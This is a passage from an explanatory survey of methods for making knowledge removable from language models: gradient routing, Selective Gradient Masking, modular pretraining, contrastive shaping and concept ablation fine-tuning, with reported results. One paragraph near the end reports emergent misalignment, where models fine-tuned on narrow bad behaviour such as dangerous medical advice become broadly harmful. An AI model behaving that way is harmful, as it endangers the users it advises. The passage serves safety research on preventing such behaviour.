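Most of the methods so far start from a finished model, so someone has to find the unwanted information before removing it. A developer who controls the training can choose a location in the model beforehand and train the model to store the information there. LACUNA planted facts this way to test unlearning methods, but the same idea can also make removal easier.

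### Gradient routing

Training calculates gradients by working backwards from the error on each example, and normally any example can change any weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the example. A mask of 1 lets a gradient through and a mask of 0 blocks it, so the developer can choose which parts of the network each example can change. The mask does not alter the forward pass, in which the network computes its answer.

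In one experiment, researchers trained an autoencoder to compress a picture of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and rebuild the picture from them. They let pictures of 0 to 4 adjust the encoder only through the first 16 numbers, and pictures of 5 to 9 only through the other 16. A new decoder that received only the second half could rebuild 5 to 9, but it produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The digits do not separate this way without the restriction, since an ordinary autoencoder trained on one group can encode the other well enough to rebuild it with little error.

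The researchers also trained a language model with 0.7 billion weights and routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to a small set of neurons. Deleting those neurons initially raised the loss by 1.94 on ordinary text and 1.69 on virology. They then repaired the model with 32 training steps on ordinary text and tried to restore its knowledge of virology with two example texts. The loss on virology was still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text. The virology figure was still 0.17 when they excluded the 20 routed tokens from the calculation, so the neurons had learned more than those tokens.

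### Reserving neurons for biology

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and made biology removable. The method has five steps:

1. In each of the model's 16 blocks, reserve one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons.
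2. Run each biology article through the whole network and calculate every gradient, then set the gradients outside the reserved part to zero. The article can change only the reserved part.
3. For a random 10% of the other articles, set the reserved part to zero during the forward pass. The network learns to work without it, and these articles cannot change it.
4. Train normally on the remaining 90%, treating them as unlabelled because some contain biology that the article labels miss.
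5. After training, set the reserved part to zero for good.

The 2024 version blocked gradients during backpropagation, which also distorted the gradients for earlier layers. Selective Gradient Masking computes all the gradients first, then discards some.

### How the reserved part absorbs unlabelled text

In the fourth step, an unlabelled passage about biology can change any weight. Cloud and colleagues proposed that the separation largely survives because the reserved part absorbs most of what the model learns from such passages.

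Suppose a model predicts a fact with the sum r + f, where r comes from the ordinary part, f comes from the reserved part, and the correct total is 1. If both start at zero and change equally, each reaches 0.5, so deleting the reserved part leaves half of the fact in the model. If labelled examples have already raised f to 0.9, the error on an unlabelled example is only 0.1, so r rises to just 0.05. Data filtering drops the labelled examples and trains normally on the rest. It uses no reserved part, so the unlabelled example can raise r to 1.

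Shilov and colleagues measured leakage in a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the part to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the part of the model reserved for Spanish, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was under 1% of the unlabelled text. Unlabelled Spanish text also produced larger gradients, relative to the size of the weights, in the reserved part than elsewhere. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. Separating two languages is an easy case, though, because many Spanish words never occur in English.

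### What removing biology cost

On Wikipedia, the researchers compared their method with two filters. The weak filter dropped biology articles from the training data, and the strict one also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They expressed each result as a compute penalty, the share of its training compute that an ordinary model could have done without and still matched the model being tested. The penalty should be high for biology and low for everything else.

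| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The figures are negative because the filtered models spent the saved training time on other articles. Shilov and colleagues report that their method gives a better trade-off than filtering because, at any given loss on the other subjects, their model had a higher loss on biology. But an owner choosing between the finished models might well prefer the weak filter, which removed nearly as much biology and did far less damage to medicine and chemistry.

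The reserved part also held little biology. The penalty on biology was 85% even before deletion, so the model had mostly failed to learn the subject. A looser version, with 256 reserved neurons per block and some shared weights that biology articles could also change, had a penalty of 30% before deletion and 88% after. This is better evidence that a model can learn a subject and store much of it separately.

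Biology knowledge removed with Selective Gradient Masking was slow to return. Shilov and colleagues trained each model on biology text until it did as well as an ordinary one. This took 92 million tokens after Selective Gradient Masking or strict filtering, 85 million after weak filtering, and only 13 million after unlearning with RMU. A generally weaker model might also relearn slowly, so the researchers repeated the test against filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same loss on general knowledge as the masked model. The masked model still took about as long as the weakly filtered one.

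### Several removable subjects in one model

These models are tiny by current standards, but Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) scaled the approach to five billion weights in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They placed a small module for each removable subject beside the ordinary feed-forward neurons in every layer. Text on a subject runs through both the ordinary neurons and that subject's module. Training on that text always updates the module but updates the ordinary neurons only some of the time (half the time in their main test). A company could then switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else.

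In a model with 800 million weights, the modules made virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp removable. One training run matched the results of five separate runs with filtered data. A simpler method, which trains on everything else first and then adds a LoRA adapter for each subject, did about as well. The modules had a clear advantage when only half the data had labels. On removed subjects, the model did only as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for both filtering and the adapters.

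A score of 60% does not mean the model kept 60% of its virology, because much of what a small model learns from a virology paper is how scientific English works, which it can also learn from other papers. Roland and colleagues suggest that this is why scores on removed subjects fell as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights. They trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes and do not know whether later training stages, such as instruction tuning, would strengthen or weaken the separation.

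### Whether entanglement causes collateral damage

Controlling separation also lets researchers test the long-held assumption that unlearning causes more collateral damage when representations overlap. The earlier comparison of image generators found more damage around concepts with more overlap, but dogs and castles differ in many other ways that could explain the result. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) kept the data and the unlearning methods fixed and varied the model.

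The researchers trained six models, each with 254 million weights, on Wikipedia. They used Selective Gradient Masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the steps, and ordinary training before that. They never deleted the reserved part, because they used the masking only for its effect on how the models arranged biology and other subjects.

To check that effect, they averaged the last layer's activations over each passage in a sample and compared the biology passages with the others in three ways. The first, the variance entanglement score, divides the spread within the two groups by the separation between them. If activations were single numbers, with biology passages at 4 and 6 and others at 0 and 2, each group would have a variance of 1, and its average would be 2 away from the overall average. The score would be (1 + 1)/(2² + 2²), or 0.25. If the biology passages were at 1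 and 3 instead, the score would be 4. The second, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the similarity of passages within each group with their similarity across groups. The third, the sliced Wasserstein distance, projects both groups onto random lines and measures how far one group's points would have to move to match the other's.

On all three measures, biology moved further from the other subjects as the share of masked training grew. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models fell into two clusters. As a control, the researchers compared subjects related to biology with the remaining subjects. The training had treated both groups alike, yet they also separated, though only a quarter to a third as much.

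They then unlearned biology from every model in three ways. Weighted gradient ascent raises the error on biology, especially on tokens that the model predicts confidently, while training on the other subjects. Weight divergence regularisation trains on the other subjects while pushing the weights away from their original values. The third was RMU. The table shows how many times greater the damage was to the most entangled model than to the most separated ones, once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

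| Method | Damage to unrelated subjects | Damage to related subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times | About 4 times |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times | Same order, overlapping errors |
| RMU | About 4 times | No clear order |

The errors on unrelated subjects also overlapped for weight divergence regularisation. RMU did very little damage to any model, and the model with 20% masked training did about as well as the most separated ones. Results were less consistent for the related subjects (medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment), which matter most because they are the most likely to be damaged. None of the three methods included training on these subjects to protect them.

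Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they changed the training procedure, which may have altered more than entanglement. Masking also concentrates biology knowledge in a few reserved weights, and it may leave less of that knowledge to forget. Shilov and colleagues' fully masked model had learned little biology, so an equal rise in loss may not mean equal forgetting. The researchers also trained only one model at each level and repeated only the unlearning. Even so, differences in the data or the unlearning method cannot explain the result, which makes it the most direct evidence so far that entanglement contributes to collateral damage.

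### Separating representations before unlearning

Another way to reduce entanglement needs no reserved weights and works on a finished model. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, train the model to represent each text in the forget set similarly to its own paraphrase and differently from retained texts. Up to a constant factor, the loss for a forget text f, its paraphrase f⁺ and a retained text r is

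−ln σ((s(f, f⁺) − s(f, r))/τ).

Here s is the cosine between two representations, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and τ sets how sharply the loss responds. With τ at 0.1, cosines of 0.8 with the paraphrase and 0.6 with the retained text give a loss of 0.13. Lowering the second cosine to 0.4 reduces the loss to 0.02.

Tang and Khanna added this loss to five unlearning methods, and a combined score for forgetting and retention rose in all 25 comparisons. The gain could have come from the extra training signal rather than the separation, so they also trained the model to separate the representations for five passes through the data, with no forgetting loss, and then ran an unmodified unlearning method for ten passes. The table gives the combined scores for Llama 3.2 3B on questions about invented authors.

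| Unlearning method | 10 passes | 15 passes | 5 passes of separation, then 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.688 | 0.734 | 0.771 |
| NPO | 0.648 | 0.654 | 0.704 |

Longer training explains more than half of the gain for SimNPO but little of it for NPO. However, the separation stage itself caused some forgetting. It roughly halved a measure of how easily someone could extract the forget texts, from 0.890 to 0.434, while the model's general usefulness fell from 0.666 to 0.637. Because some forgetting had already happened before the second stage began, not all of the remaining gain can be attributed to separation.

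The researchers also retrained the unlearned models on 40 of the forgotten examples. Within 32 steps, the model unlearned with SimNPO alone regained 53% of what it had lost. Adding the separation loss slowed recovery for SimNPO and for a second method, GradDiff, but made no useful difference for NPO, which barely recovered even without it. Tang and Khanna say the effect is to slow relearning, not prevent it.

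### Blocking directions during fine-tuning

Sometimes the unwanted information is something that a model has yet to learn. A developer may want to fine-tune a model on useful examples that also teach a bad habit. Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning for this purpose in 2025. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe how it works:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model and record how its activations differ from the original's.
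2. Find the main directions of that difference. A person or a language model reads the texts that activate each direction most strongly and picks out the unwanted ones.
3. Fine-tune the original model while replacing its activations h, at chosen layers, with h − QQᵀh. This is the projection that protected abilities in the previous section, but Q now spans the unwanted subspace.
4. Remove the projection when training ends.

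While the projection is in place, the model cannot reduce its error by using the blocked directions, so the training objective does not reward strengthening them. Concept erasure uses similar algebra but keeps the projection in the finished model.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests this kind of projection against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving dangerous medical advice, makes it harmful in general. Projecting out a particular subspace throughout fine-tuning cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while projecting out a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Applying the same projection to the weight gradients had no effect, so choosing the right directions was not enough by itself.

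A low rate of misalignment does not show that a method is selective, because, as Riché and colleagues point out, setting the learning rate to zero would also prevent misalignment. They therefore trained models on examples that taught both a wanted and an unwanted trait. In one of nine such tests, the examples were dangerous advice about extreme sports, written in French, and the model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming harmful.

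On average, concept ablation fell short of the best trade-offs between suppressing one trait and keeping the other. The margins of error were wide, though, and the researchers had modified the method to take its directions from an adapter trained on the unwanted trait. Their own method does almost the opposite of ablation. It keeps that adapter attached and frozen during training, so that training puts little pressure on the rest of the model to learn the trait, and removes it afterwards.

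Ablating a direction may remove part of the wanted trait, because a direction can carry both kinds of information. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes changing the weight gradients to remove only the misleading correlation, so the model can still use whatever else the direction represents. The method finds the direction from the weight changes that fine-tuning causes, so nobody has to label it.

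### What a developer has to settle first

Developers can use a reserved part of a model to remove only what they assigned to it. A company that sets aside neurons for virology cannot later use them to remove chemistry, or the biography of someone who has just withdrawn consent. Adding more modules helps up to a point. On children's stories, Roland and colleagues increased the number of removable topics from 4 to 20 with little change in performance on the rest, although removal became slightly less complete. Contrastive shaping lets developers decide later what to remove, but it does not prevent the information from spreading through the model.

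The developer also needs labels. Absorption makes missing labels less harmful, but it does not correct for harmless text wrongly labelled as hazardous. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Finer labels can reduce these false positives, but they also strengthen the case for plain filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested how easily models with 1.8 billion weights could regain medical knowledge. Models trained without individual medical tokens needed 13 times as much retraining text as a model unlearned with RMU, while models trained without whole medical documents needed only 1.5 times as much.

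Finally, the subjects have to be separable. Dropping only the biology articles from Wikipedia made the model slightly worse at medicine and chemistry, because biology helps to explain them. Cloud and colleagues hope that routing will reduce such trade-offs but do not expect it to eliminate them, and Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to separate abilities that overlap heavily. In the biographies, a phrase such as "trained as a midwife" reveals both gender and profession. If a developer routes the phrase to a removable gender module, deleting the module may remove some of what the model learned about midwives. If the developer leaves it in the ordinary part of the model, that part can keep the link between midwives and women.
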